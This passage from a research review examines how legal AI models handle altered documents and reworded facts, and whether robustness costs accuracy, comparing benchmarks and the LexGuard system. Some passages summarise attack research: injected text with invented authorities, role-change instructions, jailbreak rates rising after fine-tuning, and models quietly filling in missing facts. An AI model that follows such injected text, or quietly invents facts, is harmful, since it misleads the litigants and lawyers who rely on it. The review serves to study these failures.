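|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |
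| Mistral 3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |

Genuine documents raised the legal accuracy of all seven models by at least 21 points. Altered documents pushed six of the seven below 25 percent, the score expected from guessing, so the models were following the misleading text. GPT-OSS 20B scored only 35.7 percent when a fifth of the text was altered, well below its score with no documents.

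The models that used genuine legal documents best generally did worst with altered ones. The correlation between the two scores is about −0.9, or −0.6 without Llama 3.1. This fits the argument from reliance better than the results from *J&H* do, but the test's design makes the pattern hard to avoid. If a forged regulation appears to cover both fish, a careful reader with no other source will conclude that it does, while a careless reader may miss the forged clause and do better.

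Whether the answer counts as an error depends on the question. Forging a regulation doesn't change EU law, so the edit preserves the label if the question is about the law in force, but changes it if the question is about what the supplied documents provide. The prompt was between the two, instructing models to use the texts when relevant and reliable but to "remain alert to details that may be incomplete or misleading". A lawyer who suspected a forgery would look up the official text, which the models couldn't do.

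The format tests give a separate reason to be cautious about multiple-choice scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87.3 percent on three sets of law questions, but 51.8 percent when "None of the provided options is correct" replaced the right option. It still scored 65.4 percent when given only the options without the question, so some of its apparent legal knowledge must come from clues in the wording of the options.

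### What the indices measure

Molfetta and colleagues summarise the three document conditions with three indices. Their formulas become simpler if *N*, *G* and *A* stand for the shares of wrong answers with no text, genuine text and altered text:

- grounding inefficiency index = *G* ÷ *N*
- parametric override index = *N* ÷ *A*
- citation sycophancy index = *G* ÷ *A*

A low grounding inefficiency index means that genuine documents removed most of the model's errors. A high value on either of the other two indices is supposed to mean that the model resists altered documents. "Parametric" refers to knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

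A fourth index uses the format tests to measure artifact exploitation. Its numerator is accuracy at picking out the wrong options minus accuracy when no option is right, and its denominator is one minus the latter accuracy. Negative values count as zero.

The study's main evidence that larger reasoning models resist less is the override index, which is 43.1 percent for GPT-OSS 120B and 78.2 percent for Llama 3.1. But a model that answers more questions correctly without documents has a smaller *N*, which lowers its index even if *A* stays the same. For example, a model that is right 99 percent of the time without documents and 98 percent with altered ones has an index of 1 ÷ 2, or 50 percent. It looks much less resistant than Llama 3.1, even though Llama 3.1's accuracy fell much further, from 46.7 to 31.8 percent.

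The citation sycophancy index has the same problem. A model that made no errors with genuine documents would get zero, the worst possible score, even if it made only one error with altered documents.

The performance drop ratio is a fairer measure here, and it confirms the large difference between these two models that the index shows poorly. With altered documents, GPT-OSS 120B lost 79 percent of its unaided accuracy and Llama 3.1 lost 32 percent.

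### Size, reasoning training and model family

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models are more easily misled, and suggest that models trained to reason at length may be better at justifying a false source. One of their comparisons is between GPT-OSS 120B, at 13.4 percent with altered legal documents, and Qwen3 8B, at 20.3 percent, but those models come from different companies and differ in much more than size.

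Comparing models within a family gives little evidence that size affects results with altered documents. Qwen3 8B did slightly better than Qwen3 4B with these documents. GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.3 points below GPT-OSS 20B, a difference of three or four questions. The larger GPT-OSS model had higher unaided accuracy, so it lost 79 percent of that accuracy, compared with 75 percent for the smaller model, but this is a small effect for a sixfold increase in size.

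Reasoning training is harder to rule out. The study contrasts GPT-OSS with Llama 3.1 and Mistral 3, which it treats as models trained to follow instructions. Mistral 3 scored 19.5 percent, closer to GPT-OSS 20B than to Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 also used genuine documents least well, so it may rely less on documents of any kind. The GPT-OSS models ran at the "low" reasoning setting, so the results show little about the effect of longer reasoning. Running the same model with reasoning on and off would be a much better test.

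The medical results make it less likely that reasoning training has a general effect. With altered medical documents, the two GPT-OSS models scored 51.5 and 54.8 percent and Llama 3.1 scored 11.9 percent, the reverse of their order in law. Model family probably fits all the results best, but it explains little because families differ in their training data, methods and release dates.

Molfetta and colleagues also conclude that sycophancy is worse in law than in medicine. This is true of the GPT-OSS models and, by a small margin, of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the other four models scored lower with altered medical documents than with altered legal ones.

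The two tests also differ in how much a model needs the documents. A medical question usually describes the patient, and the genuine documents added at most 3 points, so a model could often answer without them. A question about how two EU acts interact depends heavily on the acts. The medical prompt also warned that the documents might be partly incorrect or irrelevant, while the legal prompt first told the model to analyse how one act affected the other. These instructions may partly explain the difference between the domains.

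### Accepting good sources and rejecting bad ones

The argument from reliance depends on a model trusting all documents to roughly the same degree. A lawyer instead checks whether a statute was in force on the relevant date, whether it applies in her jurisdiction, and whether a higher-ranking rule overrides it. A model that made the same checks could become better at both using good sources and rejecting bad ones.

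Some models can already do part of this work. In an implicit repeal, a later act displaces an earlier one without expressly repealing it. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 98.8 percent of questions about implicit repeal correctly when it had both genuine acts.

The original text of a statute or judgment doesn't show whether the statute was later repealed or the judgment was rejected by a later court. A model given only that text needs a separate record of what happened afterwards. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) describes services such as Shepard's and KeyCite, whose legal editors keep such records for US cases.

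*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) comes closest to testing both abilities in one legal system. Legal experts checked all 312 of its questions on German statutes, of which 115 depend on a recent amendment and 197 on an older version of the law. In one question, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. The order was unlawful then, but would have been lawful after an amendment that August.

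Their system finds the date in the question and retrieves only provisions that were in force on that date. For questions on recent amendments, it raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's share of correct outcomes from 24 to 87 percent. For questions on a single older provision, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's share from 35 to 79 percent. In both cases, the reasoning was fully correct only about half the time.

Removing the date filter on a subset of questions caused a substantial drop. Ordinary web search was less dependable. With it, scores were 20 to 24 points lower on the older half of the historical questions than on the newer half.

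These results show that a system can use the right version of a statute without becoming biased towards old or new law, but the filter, rather than the model, checks the version. Prior and colleagues also used different models for the recent and historical questions, and never deliberately gave a model the wrong version to test whether it would flag the error. The questions contain clear dates, which a client's account of a dispute may lack.

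Altered documents are a harder problem, because a forged regulation can have the right date, jurisdiction and rank. A model without access to an official copy can only compare the document with what it learned in training.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) shows mathematically why no fixed rule for choosing between supplied documents and the model's memory works everywhere. As in the calculation for Llama 3, a fixed rule's average score changes linearly with the share of documents that are correct. Following the documents is best when most are correct, and relying on memory is best when most are wrong. A system given this share can switch between the two.

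Suppose a document and the model's memory give different answers, and their errors are independent. If documents are right 90 percent of the time and memory 60 percent, the odds favour the document by 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 to 1. If only 30 percent of documents are right, the odds favour memory by 3.5 to 1. The size of the disagreement doesn't show which source is wrong, because it can be just as large in either case.

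Pham Van and Tran built a system in which the model writes down what it knows about the facts in a document before it answers. The system estimates how likely each of those statements is to be true, and takes the expected share of correct documents as a setting. They tested it mainly on general factual questions, scoring right answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions. With wrong documents, it scored 17.9, while the same model reading the document in the ordinary way scored −63.9. When the setting matched the true share of correct documents, the system was never significantly worse than the best of the other methods, even when every document was correct. So outside law, a system could resist wrong documents better without making worse use of correct ones.

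The system did worse on the only legal test, a set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing statutes. It scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary way of reading, because the model's own answers were wrong on 60 percent of the questions. Weighing a statute against what the model remembers helps only if the model knows something about that law. For unfamiliar or recently amended statutes, comparing the supplied text with an official copy is likely to work better.

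## What happens to accuracy when a model is made more robust

In the 2010s, researchers found that image-recognition programs would mislabel a photograph after pixel changes too small for a person to see. The standard remedy, adversarial training, adds altered photographs to the training set with their original labels. This made the programs more robust but usually less accurate on unaltered photographs. Several groups tried to explain why, and their explanations are a useful starting point for legal text.

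### Theories from image recognition

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that ordinary training picks up clues that are predictive but fragile, and that robust training has to discard them. Their proof uses an artificial dataset, but a legal example works the same way. Suppose a program predicts verdicts from one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue, perhaps a finding about intent, points to the right verdict 95 percent of the time. Each weak clue is the frequency of a word that is slightly more common in cases with one verdict than the other, but together they are right more than 99 percent of the time. An accurate program will therefore rely on the weak clues. An adversary who can shift every word frequency slightly can make all the weak clues point to the wrong verdict, but can't reverse the strong one.

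If the strong clue is right with probability *p* and the program's clean accuracy is 1 − *δ*, then:

accuracy under attack ≤ *δ* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.95, a program with 99 percent clean accuracy can score at most 19 percent under attack. To reach 99 percent, it must follow the weak clues in at least four-fifths of the cases where the strong clue is wrong. An attacked case in which the strong clue is right looks exactly like one of those cases, so the program follows the weak clues just as often there, and is wrong when it does. A program that uses only the strong clue scores 95 percent with or without the attack, so in this example robustness lowers clean accuracy by about four points.

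Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but would get wrong after some permitted change. These inputs lie close to the boundary between two answers. The model in the earlier example, which got 60 of 100 cases right and kept 54 of those answers after rewording, has a natural error of 40 percent and a boundary error of at least 6 percent. The training method TRADES minimises the error on the original inputs plus a weight times the difference between the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. In experiments with TRADES on photographs, a larger weight made the model more robust but less accurate.

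They also give an example in which the conflict is unavoidable. A line is divided into narrow strips that alternate between two classes, and an adversary can move any point by the width of a strip. A model that classifies every point correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100 percent because the adversary can always push a point into the other class. A model that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time with or without the adversary, so its robust error is 50 percent. But moving a point into the next strip changes its true class, and the formula still treats the old class as correct. The constant model, much like the one that always answers "theft", looks more robust only because the test counts the other model's correct answers as errors.

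Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) provide the strongest early evidence that too much invariance can reduce a model's sensitivity to meaningful changes. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, they made small changes to images of handwritten digits that changed which digit people saw. Models trained to be robust still gave the original answer, some provably, and training against the usual attacks made models worse at detecting these changes. This evidence depends on treating every change below a certain size as harmless.

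Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that accuracy and robustness usually don't have to conflict for real photographs. They measured the distances between images of different classes in several standard collections and found that even the closest pairs were generally much further apart than an adversary could move them. When classes are this well separated, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. They therefore blamed the observed loss of accuracy on training methods that don't find such a classifier or don't generalise well to new images.

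### From pixels to legal text

Legal cases are not well separated when distance is measured by the number of changed words. The police report of the bicycle theft shares few words with the plain account but has the same answer, while changing 2 grams of methamphetamine to 12 adds one character and can change the sentencing range. Any limit on word changes loose enough to allow the police report would also allow many changes that matter in law. A model trained to give the same answer for all changes within that limit would fail in the way Tramèr and colleagues found.

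Measuring distance by the number of legal elements that differ separates the cases better. The police report then differs from the plain account in no elements, and the honest mistake differs in one. Yang and colleagues' reply therefore applies only to a model that compares cases roughly as a lawyer does.

Accuracy and robustness don't logically have to conflict in legal tasks either. If none of the changes in a test alters the correct answer, a model that answers every possible input correctly is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. A conflict can arise only because real models make mistakes, or because the text doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer.

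The proof by Tsipras and colleagues depends on missing information, because a program that sees only the strong clue can be right at most 95 percent of the time. Legal datasets often have the same gap. A court that writes up the facts of a case already knows the outcome, and its choice of words may hint at the verdict even when the summary omits the evidence that decided it. A model can score well by learning those hints. Robust training would stop the model from relying on them and lower its score on published judgments, but a client's own account wouldn't contain the hints, so the lost accuracy may matter little in practice.

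*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), a study of language models outside law, suggests that training a model to be more robust need not lower its accuracy. The study applied adversarial training to the numbers that represent words inside a model. The average score on a set of language tests rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large, a stronger model. These gains are small, and tiny changes to the internal numbers are quite different from paraphrases, but with photographs such training usually lowers accuracy.

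In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to a prompt containing an irrelevant cue as it would without the cue, which made the model less susceptible to such cues. The training targets are the model's own answers, so the method rewards invariance but cannot correct a wrong answer to the prompt without the cue. A legal version would be only as accurate as the original model, and might overlook material facts if its designers labelled them as irrelevant cues.

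### Retrieved statutes, reasoning steps and worked examples

Hu and colleagues tried three remedies in *J&H*, all of which change only the prompt. One adds the statute closest to the facts. Another tells the model to reason step by step through the four elements of a crime. The third adds two typical cases, one of the crime and one of the similar crime. The table gives the performance drop ratio after they inserted elements from the similar crime's statute, which was the most damaging of their changes to the facts.

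| Model | No remedy | Retrieved statute | Step-by-step reasoning | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | 31.27% | 15.83% | 33.42% | 3.17% |
| ChatGLM3 | 12.26% | 5.40% | 10.71% | 6.22% |
| Llama 3 | 36.67% | 12.59% | 33.72% | 33.06% |
| Farui | 12.13% | 11.49% | 15.14% | 27.29% |

Retrieval reduced the drop for all four models, though only slightly for Farui. Step-by-step reasoning changed it by at most about three points in either direction, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the models don't understand the four elements at all. Worked examples nearly eliminated the drop for Baichuan2 and reduced it for two other models, but more than doubled it for Farui. Hu and colleagues conclude that worked examples can't improve robustness, because models get caught up in the details of the examples, but only the Farui result fits that conclusion.

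The main results don't include clean accuracy under any remedy, so they can't show whether robustness came at the expense of accuracy. A model could reduce its drop simply by doing worse on the original cases. But the figures do allow a partial check, because accuracy without the remedy is known. A remedy improves accuracy on the altered cases only if clean accuracy with the remedy exceeds this threshold:

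threshold = accuracy on altered cases without the remedy ÷ (1 − new performance drop ratio)

For Llama 3 with a retrieved statute, the threshold is 0.430 ÷ 0.8741, or about 0.49. The model's clean accuracy without the statute was 0.679, so retrieval helped on the altered cases unless it lowered accuracy on the originals by about 19 points or more. Such a drop seems unlikely, since supplying the correct statute raised the model's clean accuracy to 0.834 in another part of *J&H*. If retrieval always found the correct statute, it probably improved accuracy on both the original and the altered cases.

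For Baichuan2 with worked examples, the threshold is about 0.55, compared with a clean accuracy of 0.777 without them. For Farui it is 1.03, which is above the maximum possible accuracy of 1. Even if the examples had made Farui perfect on the original cases, a drop of 27.29 percent would have left its accuracy on the altered cases at 0.727, below the 0.746 it scored without examples. The examples therefore lowered Farui's accuracy on the altered cases, whatever they did to its clean accuracy.

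The worked examples may also have revealed part of the answer. Hu and colleagues describe them as cases of "the crime and similar crime", which suggests that one example always illustrated the correct charge. A model could use this pattern to narrow four options to two without understanding the facts. Using examples from unrelated crimes would show whether Baichuan2 had learned to compare elements or only which charges to consider.

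### How LexGuard works

LexGuard, which Chen and colleagues built alongside their test, is meant to make a model compare cases by their legal elements. It adds steps around GPT-5.2 without retraining it.

1. Language models translate statutes and judicial interpretations into formal rules. Each article has conditions on who acted, what they did and which interest the law protects. Each clause adds conditions on state of mind, harm, causation, amounts and exceptions, and has a range of penalties attached. Automated checks reject rules that are badly formed, contradictory or too broad, and known cases test whether the right rules apply.
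2. Two copies of the model, instructed to act as prosecutor and defence lawyer, read the case separately. Each lists facts and proposes statutes, and they debate statutes that are easy to confuse.
3. The system looks up the formal rules for the proposed statutes and matches the facts to the elements that each rule requires.
4. Z3, a constraint solver, checks whether the facts satisfy each rule. A constraint solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together. The system discards statutes whose conditions fail, and priority rules choose between those that remain, with specific provisions generally taking precedence over general ones.
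5. If the facts or proposed statutes conflict, the solver identifies the incompatible conditions and the models revise their work. Otherwise, a further model writes up the judgment from the solver's results without analysing the case again.

The formal rules contain no variables for the defendant's gender or wealth, so these details can't affect the solver's answer unless they change the extracted facts. The rules do include exact thresholds for drug quantities. In principle, this design can improve invariance and material sensitivity at the same time.

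The weak point is that a language model still extracts the facts. In Chen and colleagues' example, the printed case description says that a man who sold 2 grams of methamphetamine had previously undergone administrative detention and compulsory detoxification, and that police arrested him. Both agents reported that he had previous convictions and had turned himself in. The solver then approved the articles on recidivism and voluntary surrender. Its logic was sound, but the printed description mentions neither previous convictions nor a surrender. The system also has the model choose "the most reasonable default" when information is missing, so a guess can enter the formal rules as if it were an established fact.

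### LexGuard's results

The table compares LexGuard with GPT-5.2 alone and with GPT-5.2 prompted in two ways. The "reasoning" prompt gives detailed legal reasoning steps, and the "examples" prompt gives sample inputs and outputs. All figures are percentages. Change alignment and exact statutes come from the test with material changes to the facts, and invariance and attack success come from the test with misleading text.

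| System | Change alignment | Exact statutes | Invariance | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74.34 | 69.11 | 5.73 | 56.25 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 75.03 | 70.76 | 4.01 | 54.17 |
| GPT-5.2 with examples | 73.59 | 73.61 | 7.35 | 53.57 |
| LexGuard | 83.53 | 77.02 | 26.02 | 49.88 |

LexGuard's invariance was more than four times that of plain GPT-5.2, and its change alignment was nine points higher. Taken at face value, these results are the best direct evidence that a legal AI system can become more robust without becoming less sensitive to material facts. LexGuard was still not very robust, since it changed its answer in about three-quarters of the attacked cases.

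Results for the two prompting methods suggest a possible trade-off. Reasoning steps raised change alignment by 0.7 points and lowered invariance by 1.7, while examples did roughly the reverse. These differences are too small to mean much. Chen and colleagues' breakdown for LexGuard lists 268 pairs of attacked and unattacked cases, and if the prompting methods were tested on a similar number, a difference of 1.7 points is four or five cases. The pattern also disappears when sensitivity is measured more strictly, by the share of exactly correct statutes, because examples raised both that share and invariance.

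Some of LexGuard's advantage in sensitivity may come from excluding cases that it didn't finish. The scores for each type of edit cover only the cases where LexGuard returned a result, about 88 percent of the total. Those scores average 80.9 percent, almost identical to the 81.0 percent that Chen and colleagues report as its overall score on changed facts, so the overall score probably excludes the unfinished cases too. Counting them as wrong would lower the overall score to about 71 percent, slightly below plain GPT-5.2's 72.35, and change alignment to about 74 percent, also slightly below plain GPT-5.2. This comparison assumes that GPT-5.2 answered every case, but Chen and colleagues don't report whether it did.

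The attack results have a different problem. Chen and colleagues define clean-correct retention as the share of all cases that a system gets right both before and after the attack, so:

retention = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Plain GPT-5.2's retention was 0.82 percent under an attack that succeeded 56 percent of the time, which implies that it named exactly the right statutes in only 1.9 percent of the unattacked cases. LexGuard's retention of 15.71 percent implies a clean accuracy of about 31 percent, so it seems to have improved both accuracy and robustness. But the breakdown by dataset and attack puts LexGuard's clean accuracy at 5.4 to 11.4 percent, which is too low for 15.71 percent of cases to remain correct under attack. The main results and the breakdown must therefore come from different runs or scoring methods, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

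The attacks also test robustness only to added text, which contains an invented authority, a demand for a particular verdict, an instruction to play another role, or an imitation of the required output. None of the attacks rewords the facts, so the rise in invariance doesn't show that LexGuard would treat the plain account and the police report alike.

### Fewer wrong statutes and a few more omissions

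Chen and colleagues report precision and recall on ordinary cases. Precision is the share of a system's predicted statutes that apply, and recall is the share of applicable statutes that it predicts. The table covers the "specific" provisions, which define offences.

| Dataset | System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCaRDv2 | GPT-5.2 | 70.71% | 81.05% |
| LeCaRDv2 | LexGuard | 81.03% | 77.05% |
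| LEEC | GPT-5.2 | 79.73% | 76.06% |
| LEEC | LexGuard | 82.35% | 76.71% |

For every 1,000 statutes that apply in LeCaRDv2, GPT-5.2 would name about 811 correctly and add 336 that don't apply. LexGuard would name 771 correctly and add 180 that don't apply. That is 40 fewer correct statutes and about 155 fewer wrong ones, which is a good tradeoff if a lawyer has to check every suggestion, but a worse one if nobody will notice an omission.

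The loss of recall may not be real. On LEEC, a dataset that assigns statutes to each defendant separately, recall rose slightly. Chen and colleagues also tested plain GPT-5.2 on LeCaRDv2 in a second experiment, in which they removed parts of LexGuard. LexGuard's recall was almost the same as in the first, at 77.04 percent, but GPT-5.2's was lower, at 75.00 percent. LexGuard's recall was therefore four points below the plain model's in the first experiment and two points above it in the second.

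Removing parts of LexGuard had a larger effect. Without the solver, recall on specific provisions fell to 56.14 percent and precision to 66.70 percent, which gave the system a lower combined score than plain GPT-5.2. The versions without the defence lawyer or without the debate also had slightly lower combined scores than the plain model. LexGuard's improvement evidently depends on the combination of its parts, and a developer who copied only the opposing agents might make GPT-5.2 worse.

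LexGuard also did well on groups of easily confused statutes. In cases where at least one statute from the group applied, it chose exactly the right ones 88.71 percent of the time, compared with 58.57 percent for GPT-5.2. It missed an applicable statute in 9.68 percent of cases, compared with GPT-5.2's 39.39 percent, and chose a wrong similar one in 1.61 percent, compared with 6.39 percent. Precision and recall don't seem to conflict here, although LexGuard missed every applicable statute in a few small groups, such as those on smuggling and safety accidents.

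*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for an earlier version of the system, built on the older models GPT-4o and o4-mini. On specific provisions, its precision was 78.08 percent and its recall 72.15 percent, compared with 67 and 73 percent for plain GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o the retrieved text of statutes without a solver left recall unchanged and lowered precision to 59 percent. Retrieval therefore led the model to name more statutes that didn't apply, and the solver seems to have prevented that.

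The earlier study calls one of its tests a robustness test, but that test uses only label-changing edits. The score is the share of affected statutes that a system names after the edit. The earlier version of LexGuard scored 56.25 percent, GPT-4o 50.67 percent and DeepSeek V3 55.93 percent. Naming extra statutes doesn't lower the score, so a system that named every statute in the code would score 100 percent. DeepSeek V3, which tends to name too many, may have benefited from this.

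### Training on legal text and across groups

Neither *J&H* nor LexGuard changes the model itself. *Fairness Beyond Performance* (Santosh and Chowdhury, 2025) compares ways of training small models that choose from a fixed list of labels and don't write text. The models predict outcomes, issues or the severity of crimes from cases at the European Court of Human Rights, the US Supreme Court, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and Chinese courts. The paper measures whether each model works equally well for different groups, such as men and women or speakers of different languages.

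They define reliability by how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using two measures. For the first, they plot the share of wrong answers against coverage at different confidence thresholds. The area under this curve is smaller for a better model. The second measure, refinement, compares every wrong answer with every right one:

refinement = pairs in which the wrong answer has higher confidence ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

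A model with eight right answers and two wrong ones has 16 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the wrong answer has the higher confidence in four of them, refinement is 25 percent. Zero is ideal, and 50 percent is no better than chance.

Santosh and Chowdhury found that starting from a model already trained on legal text improved both accuracy and reliability. Of the 37 groups in their results, some of which overlap, the area under the curve improved for 36, and the accuracy score, which gives rare and common labels equal weight, improved for 31. For men in the Chinese cases, accuracy rose from 53.60 to 59.13 and refinement improved from 33.99 to 31.36 percent. Legal training apparently helps with both, although a model that makes fewer errors will usually have a smaller area under the curve even if its confidence is no more informative.

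They then tested several methods for reducing differences between groups. One of them, group distributionally robust optimisation, is a form of robust training that puts extra weight on the groups where the model does worst, so that performance holds up if those groups become more common. The table tallies how it compared with ordinary training in the ten combinations of dataset and group type.

| Measure | Better | Worse |
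|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 2 | 8 |
| Area under the curve | 2 | 8 |
| Refinement | 2 | 8 |
| Gap between groups in accuracy | 4 | 6 |
| Gap between groups in area | 3 | 7 |
| Gap between groups in refinement | 7 | 3 |

Group-robust training usually made the models less accurate and their confidence less informative, though most of the accuracy losses were between one and three points. This looks like the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues predicted, but the training was for a different mix of cases, not for different wording of the same case. A model can be equally accurate for men and women and still change its answer when someone rewords the facts. The results are a warning that robust training can have side effects, but they are only weak evidence about what training on paraphrases would do.

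Santosh and Chowdhury conclude that methods for reducing bias often widen the reliability gap between groups, but the result depends on the measure. The area under the curve seems to grow with the number of cases in a group. In the Chinese data, where men make up 92 percent of the training cases, the area was 1,886.90 for men and 151.24 for women, while refinement was almost the same for both. A gap in area may therefore reflect little more than group size. Group-robust training usually narrowed the gap in refinement, but in most of those cases it also made the average worse.

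A simpler method, which trains on equal numbers of cases from each group, did better on the human rights cases. When applicants were grouped by age, it raised the average accuracy score from 50.93 to 55.06, improved both measures of reliability, and narrowed all three gaps. The same method lowered accuracy and reliability on the Swiss cases, so its effect depends on the data.

Fine-tuning on legal text can also weaken a model's resistance to attack. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 500 legal questions and answers, then tried to make it produce harmful content, such as instructions for crimes. The attacks' average success rate rose from 18.8 to 21.7 percent, while scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions also raised the rate, to 20.4 percent, so the effect isn't unique to legal text.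 The study didn't test legal answers, and a model that is easier to manipulate into writing harmful text isn't necessarily easier to mislead about a charge.

### A decisive experiment

None of these studies trains a legal language model on reworded cases and then measures both its robustness and its sensitivity to material facts. Hu and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt is not enough and that future work should change how models are trained. An experiment to settle the question would produce four versions of the same starting model.

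| Version | Further training |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | Original cases only |
| C | Original cases and label-preserving edits |
| D | Original cases, label-preserving edits and label-changing edits |

Versions B, C and D should be trained on the same number of texts and for the same amount of training. Otherwise, an improvement might come from training on more legal text rather than from the edits. Comparing C with B would show the effect of robustness training alone, and comparing D with C would show whether adding material changes keeps the model from becoming too invariant. LexGuard makes about ten model calls per case, and its comparison doesn't control for this, so plain GPT-5.2 might also improve with ten attempts.

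Every test case should have both a label-preserving and a label-changing edit, so that the experiment measures both properties on the same cases. Lawyers should confirm the correct answers. Some edits should be of kinds that didn't appear in training. If C learned only that "pedal cycle" means "bicycle", it would pass a test built from the same synonyms and fail on a new paraphrase.

The prompt, supplied documents, model settings and treatment of missing answers should also stay the same. Each version should answer the original questions several times, so that ordinary variation between runs isn't mistaken for sensitivity to the edits. Coverage needs its own score, because robust training could produce a model that withholds answers, as Sahoo and Shenk's reward training did. Confidence scores would show whether the model is still less confident in the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

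The test also has to be large enough to detect a modest loss of accuracy. Suppose B and C differ in correctness on a share *d* of the cases, and their accuracies differ by *δ*. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of cases needed is roughly:

*n* = 7.84 × (*d* − *δ*²) ÷ *δ*²

If the two versions of the model differ on 10 percent of cases and the true loss in accuracy is 3 percentage points, the test needs about 860 cases. If they differ on 20 percent, it needs about 1,730. A test with 30 or 100 cases could easily miss a loss of this size, and researchers might then wrongly report that making the model more robust had not reduced its accuracy.

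The weight given to consistency should also vary, as it does in TRADES. One weight might improve both properties because the original model was poorly trained, while a higher weight makes them conflict. If C's material sensitivity falls below B's as the weight rises but D's doesn't, the conflict comes from training only on harmless edits, and developers can avoid it. If D's sensitivity falls too, the conflict is harder to avoid, at least for that model and method.

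If clean accuracy falls, the researchers should also test all four versions on facts written before the verdict, such as police reports or clients' statements. If C is less accurate than B on published judgments but equally accurate on these earlier accounts, it has probably only stopped using hints in the court's wording. If it is less accurate on both, making it more robust has made it worse at law.

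## Testing and using these models in legal practice

Few law firms or courts train their own models, so most cannot run the experiment above, but they can test a finished tool on their own work. Their requirements depend on which errors do the most harm. A firm screening contracts should worry most about missed clauses, while a court should also worry about giving different answers to two people in the same position.

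### How the balance depends on the use

Before one company buys another, lawyers screen the target's contracts for clauses that could spoil the deal, such as one that lets a major customer leave if the company changes owners. A lawyer can check a false alarm in a few minutes, but the buyer could lose that customer if the clause is missed. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on this kind of task, using 4,128 questions about 102 commercial contracts. About 30 percent of the questions had a relevant clause to find.

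They report two scores that combine precision and recall, with F2 giving more weight to recall:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)
- F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

Together, the two scores determine precision and recall, which are more useful to a lawyer than either score. The last column of the table shows how often the model answered "no related clause" when there was one.

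| Model | F1 | Implied precision | Implied recall | False "no related clause" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 0.641 | 60% | 69% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.497 | 38% | 71% | 1.1% |

GPT 4.1 has the higher F1, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is probably the better choice for screening. Recall counts an answer as a miss unless it covers the whole marked passage. Most of both models' misses were incomplete or misplaced extracts, which at least give a lawyer something to check. A false "no related clause" answer gives her no reason to look, and GPT 4.1 made that error about 88 times, compared with about 14 for Gemini. Gemini also raised roughly 800 more false alarms, or about 11 for each false "no related clause" answer it avoided. Most buyers would accept that for a clause that could end the deal, though perhaps not for a routine notice clause.

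Lawyers doing research can tolerate more variation, because they can read the cited authorities and ask again. They mostly need the tool to fit its answer to the jurisdiction and date in the question, and to indicate when it has found nothing.

Members of the public are less able to check an answer, and their questions are often harder to answer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* reports that about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer. People without lawyers often bury or omit important facts. A good tool should ignore their spelling mistakes, but it shouldn't give a confident answer when a material fact is missing. If a tenant asks whether her landlord can evict her, for example, the tool should ask where she lives if she hasn't said. The same paper cites research outside law in which models filled in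 missing details without saying so 41.1 percent of the time.

People also ask questions based on mistaken assumptions. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested legal research systems that use retrieval. One question was how the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, although it has no such requirement. On GDPR questions written by a legal expert, all six systems made unsupported claims most often when the question had a false premise, in 11.5 to 53.9 percent of those answers, depending on the system.

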